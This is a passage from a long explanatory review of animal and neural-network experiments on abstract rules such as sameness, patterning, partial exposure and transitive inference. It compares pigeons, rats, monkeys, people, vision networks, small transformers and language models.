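The same networks had also learned to report whether the lower shape lay to the left or right of the upper one, and they did this almost perfectly on all four new kinds of shape. So the new drawings had not disrupted them in general, as novelty seems to have disrupted Rio the sea lion. They had learned a rule about position that applied to any shape, but their ability to judge sameness was tied to the kinds of shape they knew. Networks that received each shape in a separate channel, the arrangement that had worked so well for Kim and colleagues, did better on some of the new sets but still failed on others.

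Nautilus quoted Puebla as saying it was "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem of judging whether two shapes are the same by themselves. Funke agreed that Puebla's results suggested the networks were still not generalising the concept of sameness, but she advised caution about claiming that they cannot learn it.

### Pretraining on captioned photographs

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied both the network's design and its pretraining, meaning its earlier training on another task. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and can compare any patch with any other from its first layer on. Some networks started from random weights, some had been pretrained to label photographs, and others had been pretrained to match 400 million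 images to their captions, by a method called CLIP.

The researchers then trained each network to judge sameness on one of four kinds of picture: wavy outlines ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. Each kind had 1,200 objects for training and 100 others for testing. After training, they froze the weights and tested each network on all four kinds. The table gives the median accuracy of the CLIP-pretrained vision transformer over five training runs.

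| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Networks trained on squiggles transferred to every other kind of image tested. Networks trained on coloured shapes judged photographs perfectly but performed at chance on squiggles, so testing them only on photographs would have suggested full transfer to a new kind of image. A badly placed decision threshold explained only part of the failure on squiggles.

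For the networks trained on coloured shapes, different objects in the training pictures always differed in shape, colour and texture at once, so a network could get every answer right by comparing only one or two of these. When Tartaglini and colleagues tested these networks on pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes, the networks called 89% of the pairs "same". Networks trained on the same shapes in plain grey did so for only 2%. The coloured-shapes networks had evidently learned a rule, but it was closer to "same colour and texture" than to the intended one, much as the pigeons with 16 icons may have judged variety. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, which is probably why training on them worked best.

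In all of these pictures, copies of the same object matched pixel for pixel, so a network might have compared tiny patches instead of whole shapes. The researchers therefore made 1,024 realistic images of 3D objects on a table, turning each object at random so that copies never matched exactly. The CLIP-pretrained vision transformers scored 80–90% on these images without any further training. The other networks did not transfer reliably.

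Without pretraining, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer both stayed at chance, even on new squiggles. CLIP pretraining helped most, which Tartaglini and colleagues suggest may be due to the number of images, their variety, or captions with phrases such as "two of" or "same". Much of the necessary information was already in the network before it trained on the task. With the pretrained weights left unchanged, a simple classifier trained on the network's output reached 80–100% accuracy on new objects of the trained kind.

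It is therefore hard to tell whether CLIP pretraining taught these networks the relation or made a vast range of shapes familiar. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the table well, because the networks trained on photographs had the same pretraining as those trained on squiggles and still failed on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues also cite later work by Lepori and others, who looked inside vision transformers and found that their early layers compare whole objects, however far apart the objects are, which is some evidence of a real comparison. But the squiggle-trained network was not entirely dependable, since one of its five runs ended with much lower accuracy on the other kinds of picture, which can't be seen from the median.

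### Successive glimpses

A network can also do well without pretraining if its designers build more of the comparison into it. The system in *Mind the GAP* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024) was inspired by human eye movements. It first compares each small patch of a picture with its neighbours and marks the patches that stand out most, such as the corners of a shape. It then takes a close-up of the most conspicuous spot, blocks that spot out to avoid returning to it, and moves on to the next. This produces a list of close-ups and a list of their locations.

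A second network, called an Abstractor, then processes the two lists separately. It uses the close-ups only to calculate how strongly each glimpse relates to every other, and it passes on the locations, weighted by these strengths. The final decision therefore depends on where the related parts are and hardly at all on what they look like. This design is close to a built-in instruction to compare parts, so training only has to teach the system which pattern of relations means "same".

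Kolner and colleagues trained the system on the original wavy outlines and tested it on 13 other kinds of shape, the nine that Puebla and Bowers used first and the four they added later. It averaged 89.6% over ten training runs. A ResNet averaged 71.2%, and the best of the other systems averaged 79.8%. The Abstractor without glimpses averaged 66.2%, and glimpses with an ordinary transformer in place of the Abstractor averaged 76.3%, so the result depended on both parts. The system's scores were fairly even across the 13 kinds, though slightly lower on rectangles and straight lines.

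The network had trained on only one kind of shape, so its advantage cannot come from familiarity with a wider range of shapes. But its designers had built in much of the rule. The result shows that a system can apply the relation to unfamiliar shapes once something directs it to compare parts. It provides less evidence about whether a network would discover the comparison without such direction. Wright's pigeons seem to have had similar help, because having to peck the sample 20 times probably made them attend to it.

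### Small networks trained for transfer

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used the small networks of 2018 and changed only the training method, to meta-learning. Meta-learning usually prepares a network to learn many different tasks quickly. Here, every task was to judge whether shapes were the same or different, each with a different kind of shape from the ten that Puebla and Bowers had first used.

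Training proceeds in short episodes, each with a single kind of shape. A copy of the network receives 4 to 10 labelled pictures and adjusts its weights to them. If *θ* stands for the original weights, *L* for the error on the labelled pictures and *α* for the size of the adjustment, the copy's new weights are

*φ* = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*).

The copy then judges three further pictures. The training program changes the original weights *θ* so that a copy adjusted in the same way would make smaller errors on those three. Unlike ordinary training, which rewards a network for getting its training pictures right, meta-learning rewards it for learning things from some pictures that help with others. This should favour learning the relation over details of particular shapes.

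With ordinary training on the same pictures, the small networks stayed close to chance on most kinds of shape, even when tested on new pictures of kinds they had trained on. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on such pictures. Gupta and colleagues then left one kind out of training at a time and tested the network on it. Accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds and lower for arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, the three kinds on which Puebla and Bowers' much larger networks had also done worst. Accuracy was lowest for bent lines but still above chance.

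Variety alone cannot explain the improvement, because the networks with ordinary training saw the same variety and learned almost nothing. But the three weak results suggest that what the network learned still depended partly on how the shapes looked.

The scores may not be equivalent to first-trial performance, either. If the test episodes had the same form as the training episodes, the network adjusted its weights to ten labelled pictures of the new kind before it answered. Thomas and Noble's rats showed how much difference even one trial with feedback can make. But ordinary training with thousands of pictures had failed to teach the relation, so ten could hardly have taught it to a network that had not already learned most of it. They might well have helped the network adapt to a new style of drawing.

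### Matching pairs by their relation

Relational matching is a harder version of the task. The sample is a pair, and the right choice is another pair with the same relation between its members. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is AB, the right choice is CD and the wrong one is EE. Recognising an item from the sample doesn't help, because the right choice need not contain any of the same items. The capuchins and baboons described earlier had great trouble with a version of this task when each array contained only two icons.

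Kolner and colleagues tested their glimpse system on a simplified task, in which a network sees two rows of shapes and has to say whether both show the same relation. They trained it on very few pictures and tested it with new shapes. It scored 96.3%, compared with 91.6% for a system with a module pretrained to pick out separate objects and 49.9% for a ResNet. The Abstractor without glimpses scored 51.3%. On more realistic pictures of 3D objects, the glimpse system scored 95.9% and the closest competing system scored 96.3%, but the competing system's object-finding module had already been trained on shapes from the test set. When the researchers added a pyramid and a ring, which were new to both systems, the glimpse system did better.

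Language models can be given the test in letters. *Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability* (2024), a preprint without peer review, reports that none of the models it tested, including GPT-4 and five small open models, learned to choose correctly within 25 trials. The prompt told the model to guess which of two pairs was correct and gave two solved examples, but did not state the rule. After each guess, the model was told whether it was right. The researchers suspected that the models might not receive a pair such as "AA" as two separate letters, because language models read text in chunks that can contain several letters. They repeated the test with pairs of words on two of the small models, and both were still guessing after 100 trials.

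When the researchers then explained the rule, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restated it correctly at each step but still chose wrongly. This result counts against treating a correct statement of a rule as evidence that a system uses it. Unfamiliar items cannot explain these failures, since every letter was familiar to the models.

But the result is weak evidence about language models in general. Two examples fit many rules, including "take the second pair, then the first". The researchers did not ask the models to reason step by step before answering, though they suggest testing this next. The experiment also used models available in January 2024, which companies have since replaced with far more capable ones.

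### The squiggle-trained network and the three criteria

The vision transformer that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles scores best on differently drawn pictures, so it is the best candidate for meeting the criteria of Katz, Wright and Bodily.

Photographs and coloured shapes look very unlike squiggles, so compared with the network's training on the same/different task, the test items meet Katz and colleagues' demand for new and dissimilar items. Its pretraining leaves some doubt, because the items may not have been new compared with the 400 million captioned images it used. Those must include a great many photographs of objects, and probably some of two identical objects side by side. However, the network had not learned to answer "same" or "different" to those images, just as a monkey in an experiment has usually seen plenty of objects before.

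The experiment meets the condition about repetition. The 100 test objects of each kind appeared in many pictures, but the network could not learn from them during the test because its weights were frozen and it got no feedback. Experiments with animals cannot guarantee this, because an experimenter cannot stop a pigeon from learning during a test.

The network was almost as accurate on the other three kinds of flat picture (96.7% to 99.1%) as on new squiggles (99.6%). With 6,400 pictures in each test set, 99.6% corresponds to about 26 errors and 96.7% to about 211, so the difference is probably real. The microcalcification test used only four birds, too few to confirm even a much larger gap. It seems unreasonable to class 96.7% as partial transfer, as the criterion strictly requires, when the network gets 29 out of 30 photographs right. Its 80–90% accuracy on 3D objects is partial transfer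 on any reading, although those pictures also required it to recognise an object from a different angle, which it had not been trained to do.

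## Experiments in which similarity and rule predict opposite answers

The pigeons could have classified new tissue slides correctly because the slides resembled trained ones, but resemblance to trained items does not indicate the correct response to a pair of new pictures in the same/different task. An animal that has not learned the rule should therefore score at chance on such pairs. An animal that has learned it might also score at chance if it is wary of the new pictures.

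Experimenters can learn more from items for which resemblance to trained ones gives the wrong answer. On these items, an animal that has learned the rule should score above chance, and one that goes by resemblance should score below it. Fear or inattention would leave the score near 50%, so a score of 20% is good evidence that the animal is choosing by resemblance.

### A pair does the opposite of its parts

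Shanks and Darby published an experiment of this kind with people in 1998. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015) describes it and reports wide agreement that simple associations cannot explain rule-following in this task.

The participants learned which cues led to an outcome. In negative patterning, cues A and B each lead to the outcome alone, but not together. In positive patterning, neither C nor D leads to the outcome alone, but the two together do. Both cases follow the rule that a pair of cues has the opposite effect from each cue alone.

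Participants also learned about some incomplete sets. They saw that I and J each led to the outcome, but never saw the two together. They saw that the pair KL did not lead to it, but never saw K or L alone. The test then presented the missing items.

| What participants had learned | New item | Answer by similarity | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and J each lead to the outcome | IJ | Outcome | No outcome |
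| KL does not lead to the outcome | K or L alone | No outcome | Outcome |

Participants who had been very accurate in training tended to answer by the rule, while less accurate participants tended to answer by similarity.

An animal can get all the trained items right without the rule if it treats each pair as an extra cue in its own right. Suppose that it adds up the strengths of all the cues present. It might give A and B a strength of 1 each and the combination AB a strength of −2, which makes 0 in total, so it expects nothing. For positive patterning, C and D would have a strength of 0 and the combination CD a strength of 1. Now the animal meets I and J together for the first time. Each has a strength of 1, but the combination is new and has none, so the total is

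1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The animal should therefore expect the outcome at least as strongly as it does after I or J alone, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

The experiment needs both positive and negative patterning. An animal trained only on negative patterning might learn that pairs lead to nothing, because all pairs are similar in being pairs, and it would then seem to apply the rule to IJ. Maes and colleagues say this could explain rule-like results after training on negative patterning alone, which is how an earlier study trained rats.

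### Rats, pigeons and people on the same problems

Maes and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the full procedure with animals. They began with 24 rats, which could earn water by pressing a lever during certain cues. The cues were 30-second sounds and lights, such as a buzzer and a flashing lamp. The rats trained on one problem of each kind for 27 days, although by the fourth day they were pressing more during the rewarded cues than during the others. Over the next nine days they also learned about two more cues, E and F, which brought water for only half of the rats.

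On day 37 the rats met E and F together for the first time, and pressing brought no water. By the rule, the rats that had earned water with E and F should have pressed less than the others, but they pressed about 34 more times in the 30 seconds. The researchers also classified each rat individually, counting it as following the rule if its pressing for the pair differed from its pressing for E and F alone, in the direction the rule requires, by at least one standard deviation of its scores on similar trials. None of the 24 rats met this standard.

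In a close copy of the experiment, 48 student volunteers pressed a space bar to earn gold coins. Those who had earned coins with E and F pressed more for the pair, so on average the students went by similarity, much as the rats had. But 26 of the 48, 13 in each group, met the standard for following the rule, which the group average did not show.

In the rat experiment, rats that had earned nothing with E and F pressed little for the pair, as similarity predicts, but they would have done the same if they had learned nothing about E and F. The pigeon experiment avoids this ambiguity because every item required a left or right response. The items were Chinese characters, shown singly or in pairs. Six birds learned two complete problems, one of each kind, and parts of four others. In two of these four, the birds had seen only the single characters, and in the other two only the pairs.

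Maes and colleagues then added the missing items. The six pigeons scored between 63% and 81% on the trained items but between 6% and 38% on the new ones, averaging about 20%. A bird that had failed to learn would have scored about 50%. The bird that was most accurate on trained items was the least accurate on new ones. The pigeons got food for correct answers during this session, which should if anything have raised their scores.

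Another 25 people completed a version with the same characters, which none of them could read. Sixteen scored above 50% on the new items, and Maes and colleagues count all of them as following the rule. That criterion is lenient, because three of the sixteen scored only 54% to 58%, and one of those three got only 48% of the trained items right, so they may have been guessing. Without these three, 13 of the 25 people still followed the rule, compared with none of the pigeons. The researchers let people take the test once they reached 75% accuracy in training, to match the pigeons, but earlier studies suggest that a clear majority of people follow the rule only after reaching about 90%.

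People and pigeons had already differed during training. In the first problem, a single character might mean "left" and a pair "right", and the second problem reversed this. All seven pigeons that started the second problem scored below 50% in their first session, as though they had learned to respond to the amount on the screen. People found the second problem easier than the first, perhaps because they had begun to notice that pairs and single characters always required opposite responses.

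### Other evidence for rules in rats

Rats have done better in some other tasks. Maes and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Murphy and others in which rats extended simple rules about the order of events to new sequences. Human infants can do something similar from about seven months. Maes and colleagues think such rules are probably easier to detect than the rule about pairs.

An animal that already knows that one cue leads to an outcome usually learns little about a second cue added to the first, an effect called blocking. Beckers and his colleagues reported that blocking in rats depended on what the rats had previously learned, with different cues, about whether the effects of two cues add up. They concluded that the rats had extracted a rule about adding and applied it to the new cues. Two other groups have since explained the result with associative models, and a later paper disputes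 their explanations.

Maes and colleagues are more sceptical about matching and same/different experiments with pigeons, because the sample or first picture always came before the choice, so a bird could have responded to whether it had just seen a picture. This is a fair objection to the claim that the birds compared two pictures. But "choose the one you have just seen" works with any picture, so it still counts as a rule in the sense used here.

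### Pigeons sorting striped patches

Pigeons have also passed a transfer test that researchers had treated as a sign of rule use in people. In *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Qadri, Ashby and colleagues (2019) trained birds to sort striped patches into two categories. The patches varied in the tilt and spacing of their stripes. Only one of these features mattered for some birds, while others had to use both because the boundary between the categories was diagonal. The birds trained on patches from one part of the range, then took a test on patches from another part, during which every choice brought food.

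The three birds that had learned a one-feature task scored 64%, 64% and 81% on the new patches. The four that had learned a diagonal task scored 32%, 42%, 46% and 47%. People show the same contrast, although they transfer almost perfectly on the one-feature task. This contrast had led researchers to think that people use a rule for the one-feature task and learned associations for the diagonal one.

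But a bird could produce both results with associations alone, if it had linked each tilt and each degree of packing to a response separately. In one version of the one-feature task, with both features scaled from 0 to 100, the two categories had average tilts of about 36 and 64. These averages stayed the same in the test, and only the packing changed. A bird that had linked those tilts to the right responses would do well on the new patches without a rule.

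In the diagonal task, such a bird would get the new patches wrong. In one version, category A had an average tilt of 21 and packing of 40, while category B had an average tilt of 40 and packing of 21. New patches in category A had an average tilt of 60 and packing of 79. Their tilt was about 20 points from B's and their packing about 40 points from A's, so the link to B is stronger and the bird should choose B. By the same reasoning, it should put new B patches in category A. All four birds scored below 50%, although only the lowest score was reliably below chance.

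Qadri and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Both groups of birds needed about 30 sessions to learn their task, whereas people and monkeys learn one-feature tasks faster. In a second experiment, two of the three birds trained on the one-feature task did better on patches near the boundary between the categories than on patches far from it, although an animal applying the rule should find the distant ones easiest. The explanation is tentative, since it relies on seven birds and no single model fitted all of them best. Even so, success on new patches can come from associations, because resemblance to trained patches gave the right answers in the one-feature task.

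### Partial exposure

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a comparable test for machine learning. A learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green ones are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle in training, and the test is what it calls one. The training examples come in three versions:

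| Version | Training examples | Name for a green circle by the rule | Name by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict version, the names could depend on colour or on shape, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot version, only colour distinguishes the examples, and a learner would call the green circle "dax" whether it used the colour rule or similarity. The partial-exposure version adds a purple circle to the examples. The colour rule already gives the right name for the purple circle, so a learner using that rule has no reason to change its answer. For a learner that goes by similarity, the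 two names are now equally good, because the green circle has the same colour as the green diamond and the same shape as the purple circle.

Similarity predicts a tie here instead of the wrong answer, so the test is less decisive than patterning. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measured how far accuracy falls from the zero-shot version to partial exposure. They checked the measure on simple statistical models whose strategy they knew. Accuracy did not fall for a model that could draw only a straight boundary between the categories, and it fell a great deal for one designed to go by similarity. The drop for small neural networks was between these two.

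They then trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. In the partial-exposure version, the training set might contain negative reviews with and without the word but positive reviews only without it, and the test would use positive reviews that contain it. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot version and 30% with partial exposure, so the extra training examples lowered it by 54 percentage points. However, the network scored only about 20% in the cue-conflict version, so it relied much more on the word than on the sentiment. That bias must explain part of the drop, and it explains why the partial-exposure score fell below 50%.

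Networks that classified photographs of faces showed a smaller effect, which remained after Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for such preferences. One network learned to judge whether a face was male without seeing any blond men. It correctly identified 60% of blond men when its training photographs included blond women, and 75% when they did not. The network did better with less varied training data, although engineers usually expect variety to help.

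Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the correlation between hair colour and sex in the training photographs does not fully explain the drop. Networks trained on other sets with the same correlation did much better. This improvement is not surprising, because those sets included some examples of the combination used in the test, but it shows that the correlation alone does not determine how well a network will do. They also say that people usually follow the rule after partial exposure, but they did not test any people.

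### Learning from weights and from prompts

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used partial exposure to compare two ways a transformer can learn. They gave small transformers strings of numbers in place of coloured shapes. Half of each string stood for one feature and half for the other, so neither feature was easier to learn.

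In one experiment, Chan and colleagues kept each item's label the same throughout training, so the networks had to store the labels in their weights. When tested on the missing combination, these networks always followed the rule. In another experiment, the researchers reassigned the labels for every sequence, so the networks had to get them from 12 labelled examples in the prompt. These networks gave each of the two labels that similarity allowed equally often. The prompts also contained a third label, attached to unrelated items, which let the researchers distinguish this even split from random guessing.

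The result for learning in weights does not fit well with the results for film reviews and faces, where networks also learned in their weights but relied partly on similarity. Chan and colleagues used transformers and very clean artificial items, while Dasgupta's team used other kinds of network and natural data. The experiments do not show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

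Chan and colleagues then gave language models the task in words. The prompt might call a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep", then ask about a blue triangle. For comparison, they left out the red square, which removes the evidence that colour determines the label. A model that goes purely by similarity should answer both prompts the same way. A model with 70 billion parameters (weights) chose the colour-based answer more often when the red square was there, and chose by shape more often when the examples pointed to shape, so it was partly following the rule. A model with 7 billion parameters followed the rule less, and one with 1 billion went almost entirely by similarity.

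The researchers suggest that ordinary text contains many rule-like patterns and that larger models learn to use them. They could not vary the text on which the language models had trained, so they tested the idea by training a small transformer on sequences that had the same form as the test and in which only the rule gave the right answer. The transformer then followed the rule on new sequences every time. Making the small transformers larger without changing their training had not had this effect.

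The amount of training can also matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that learned to continue sequences produced by a set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. A network could estimate these probabilities from the sequence in its prompt, which works for any process, or it could identify which trained process had produced the sequence and use the probabilities it had stored for that one. With an intermediate number of processes in training, the network first used the general method and later relied on the stored probabilities. This is a different test from partial exposure, so it does not directly confirm Chan's results, but it suggests that the way a network uses its prompt may change during training.

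### Inability or preference

In patterning and in partial exposure, both similarity and the rule fit the training items, so training does not correct a learner that goes by similarity. Its answers to the new items show only which strategy it used, not whether it could have learned the other. Chan's small transformers are the clearest example. They went by similarity when either strategy would work in training and by the rule when only the rule would, so they had preferred similarity even though they were able to learn the rule.

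The same seems to be true of some people. Maes and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Wills and others in which people who had mastered the patterning problems still relied on similarity when they had to do another task at the same time. They could presumably have used the rule without the second task.

There is no such demonstration for rats and pigeons. Maes and colleagues point out that their animals trained on very few complete problems, and that pigeons learned the same/different rule only with far larger sets of pictures. Humans also have much more experience with opposites. Training on more patterning problems might teach animals the rule, and until someone tries this, the results cannot show that rats and pigeons are incapable of learning it.

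Alternatively, the animals may have found the task so hard that they memorised each pair separately and never noticed what the pairs had in common. Maes and colleagues reply that people who learned slowly were not reliably less likely to use the rule. They add that animals with entirely separate memories of the pairs would have had no basis for answering the new items, whereas the rats and pigeons consistently answered them by similarity.

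The pigeons' later training suggests more than a preference for similarity. After the first test session, five of the six birds had 45 to 50 further sessions with all six problems complete. They now regularly missed out on food when they went by similarity, while the rule would have given the right answer on every trial. None reached 80% correct in two consecutive sessions. They evidently found the rule very hard to discover, although six problems may still have been too few to learn it from.

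## Ordering items never compared before: monkeys, networks and GPT-4o

Transitive inference is the step from "Ann is taller than Beth" and "Beth is taller than Carol" to "Ann is taller than Carol". To test animals for it, experimenters arrange five pictures, A to E, in an order that the animal never sees. They train it on neighbouring pairs only, giving it food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Then they show it B and D together for the first time. As in Wright's untrained displays of a duck, an apple and grapes, the items are familiar and only their combination is new.

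The test leaves out the end pictures because an animal could get those pairs right from rewards alone. A always brings food and E never does, so an animal that didn't know the order would still have reason to choose A over C, and C over E. B, C and D each bring food in one training pair but not in another. B and D are the only pair of these that the animal has not already compared, so a fair test needs at least five pictures.

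Bryant and Trabasso introduced the five-item version in 1971, for children. Piaget had found that children could not solve verbal problems of this kind until they were about seven. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that Bryant and Trabasso suspected the children were failing because of memory, not logic. They drilled children on pairs of coloured rods until they knew every pair well, and even four-year-olds then chose correctly between B and D. Squirrel monkeys and chimpanzees later passed similar tests. In 1997 Dusek and Eichenbaum called the choice of B "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference". Allen (2006) disagrees, because by then researchers had found a way for an animal to choose B without inferring anything.

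### Value transfer

That explanation came from an experiment with pigeons. In 1991, von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues reported in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* that four birds had learned all four pairs of white shapes after 125 sessions, or about 5,000 trials. Each bird then saw B and D together 12 times, with no food for either choice. The birds chose B 87.5% of the time. They showed no preference between shapes they had never seen, so the apparatus was not cueing their choices.

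B and D had brought food equally often, but B had appeared alongside A, which always brought food, while D had appeared alongside C, which brought food only half the time. Von Fersen and colleagues suggested that some of the winning picture's value transfers to the picture it beats. If *R*ᵢ is the share of trials on which choosing picture *i* brings food, and *V*ᵢ₋₁ is the value of the picture that beats it, then

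*V*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + *a* *V*ᵢ₋₁,

where *a* is a number between 0 and 0.5. With *a* = 0.4, the values are:

| Picture | Its own reward rate | Transferred value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.34 | 0.84 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 | 0.34 |

A bird that always picks the picture with the higher value will choose B (0.90) over D (0.84). It doesn't need to know that the pictures have an order.

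The theory also predicts that the birds will find it harder to choose between D and E if they learn that E beats a new picture, F. Without F, the gap in value between D and E is about 0.51, so the pair should be easy. Adding F raises E's reward rate from 0 to 0.5, which brings its value close to D's. Von Fersen and colleagues added a picture at each end of the series, which by the same calculation leaves a gap of less than 0.003. With further training, the birds went from doing very well on D and E to doing worse on that pair than on any other.

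They then closed the series into a loop by training the birds to choose the last picture over the first. Every picture was now the correct choice half the time, so the pictures' values should have become equal and the birds should have been unable to learn the pairs. One of the four birds stopped responding and another stayed at chance. The other two did learn the pairs, presumably by memorising each one, but were at chance on pairs they had not trained on.

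The theory did not fit all the results. It puts the values of A and B only 0.10 apart, far closer than those of D and E, yet the birds did equally well on both pairs in the five-picture series. Von Fersen and colleagues nevertheless proposed that monkeys, apes and people might also solve the task by value transfer.

### Rewarding the wrong picture

Value transfer and simpler reward theories both predict that extra rewards for D should make an animal choose it over B, and experimenters can test this. With the values in the table, D would overtake B if D's own reward rate rose from 0.50 to about 0.56.

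Lazareva and Wasserman tried this in *Transitive inference in pigeons* (2012). After the usual training, they gave pigeons many extra trials with D and E, until D had brought food more often than B. The birds still preferred B. The researchers also measured how strongly the birds associated each picture with food, and none of these measures correlated with the choices between B and D.

The result also counts against more elaborate reward theories. Wynne, one of the value-transfer team, had argued in *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (1995) that a standard model of reward learning could explain every result on transitive inference published by then. But in *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman found that neither Wynne's model nor a similar one predicted their pigeons' choices.

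Some pigeons may still rely on reward. On Drake University's *relational learning* page, Lazareva's laboratory describes an experiment in which damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired only the birds that had not been choosing by reward value. Other species may rely on reward more generally. The title of a paper on smells, *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, suggests that bees do.

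Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, put reward in conflict with list order throughout the experiment. Four rhesus monkeys learned lists of seven photographs, A to G, by touching one of two photographs on a tablet. In one condition, a correct choice earned one drop of water for A, two for B, and so on up to six for F. If a monkey always chose B when it appeared in training, B would average one drop per appearance, because it was correct half the time. D would average two drops in the same way. A monkey that went by average reward would therefore choose D over B. Value transfer would not change this preference, because with *a* = 0.4, B would be worth 1.4 drops and D about 2.8.

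After several sessions with neighbouring pairs, the monkeys worked on all 21 possible pairs for two or three sessions of up to 600 trials. Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to a program that estimates the reward for choosing each picture and tends to choose the one with the higher estimate. With the reversed rewards, the program never exceeded 60% correct under any setting, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys did clearly better, though they learned more slowly than when earlier pictures earned larger rewards, so reward influenced their choices but did not determine them.

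The evidence from first trials is weaker. Each monkey learned only six lists with the reversed rewards, and so had six first trials for each untrained pair without end pictures. The monkeys performed close to chance on these trials. Jensen and colleagues estimated from later trials that the monkeys had probably started above chance, but by then the monkeys were getting water for correct choices and could have been learning the new pairs. The program's results do not rule out that learning, because the program learned a value for each picture and could not memorise pairs.

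Another experiment suggests that monkeys learn something that carries over from one list to the next. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, began each seven-picture list with a block of trials on only the two lowest-ranked pictures, F and G. Each monkey had therefore earned many rewards for choosing F before it saw the other five pictures. Over many sessions, the monkeys learned to expect a new picture to beat F, whereas people doing the task for the first time briefly favoured F. A monkey can't have learned to prefer a particular photograph before seeing it, so it must have learned how these lists worked.

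### A mental line

A rival explanation is that the animal places the pictures along a mental line and picks whichever is nearer the winning end. On this account, the animal is less sure of some positions than others, and it easily confuses two pictures that lie close together.

Jensen and colleagues model this by treating each remembered position as a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. On each trial, the animal in effect draws a position at random from each picture's curve and chooses the picture with the higher one. Leaving aside occasional random guesses, the probability of choosing B over D is

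Φ((*μ*_B − *μ*_D) / √(*σ*_B² + *σ*_D²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If neighbouring pictures are one unit apart and every *σ* is 1, the animal will be right 76% of the time about neighbours, 92% about pictures two steps apart and 98% about pictures three steps apart.

Accuracy usually rises with distance in the series, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. People show it, and so did Jensen's monkeys and von Fersen's pigeons with seven pictures. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four hens did better than chance on B and E, but only two did on B and D, and only one on C and E.

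The distance effect is strong evidence against the most literal kind of inference, in which an animal works out that B beats D by recalling that B beats C and C beats D. The animal would need to recall more pairs to compare B and E, giving it more chances to go wrong, so its accuracy should fall with distance rather than rise. However, the effect is consistent with both a mental line and value transfer, because values also differ more between pictures that are further apart.

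In both explanations, the animal has a number for each picture and chooses the picture with the larger number. They differ over whether the numbers come from reward or from information about order, and Jensen's results with reversed rewards favour order. Neither explanation requires the animal to reason that B must beat D because B beats C and C beats D. If B's number is larger than C's and C's is larger than D's, then B's is larger than D's, so the animal chooses B over D without that reasoning.

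### Why simple networks rank items

Neural networks also tend to pass the test, even when nobody designed them to order items. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, developed a theory of why this happens. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, restate and extend the theory.

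The theory concerns a network that receives a pair of items and should return +1 if the first one wins and −1 if the second does. Its first layer mixes the inputs using fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The network's output for items *j* and *k* then has the form

*f*(*j*, *k*) = *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ + *t*ⱼₖ,

where *r*ⱼ is a rank for each item and *t*ⱼₖ is a correction for one particular pair. For a pair outside the training set the correction is zero, so the network answers by comparing ranks.

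It could have stored its four training answers in the corrections and kept every rank at zero, as the two pigeons apparently did with the loop. The theory explains why it doesn't. Many sets of weights fit the training pairs equally well, and the usual training methods tend to find small ones. The cost to minimise is

2/(1 − *α*) × Σ*r*² + 1/*α* × Σ*t*².

The number *α* measures how far the first layer blends the two items into a single pattern. It runs from 0, where the items are represented separately and the network can only rank, to 1, where they are fully blended and the network can only memorise pairs. A typical network with one hidden layer has an *α* of about 0.15, which makes corrections inefficient. Ranks are also efficient because the rank of C, for example, helps with both pairs that contain it.

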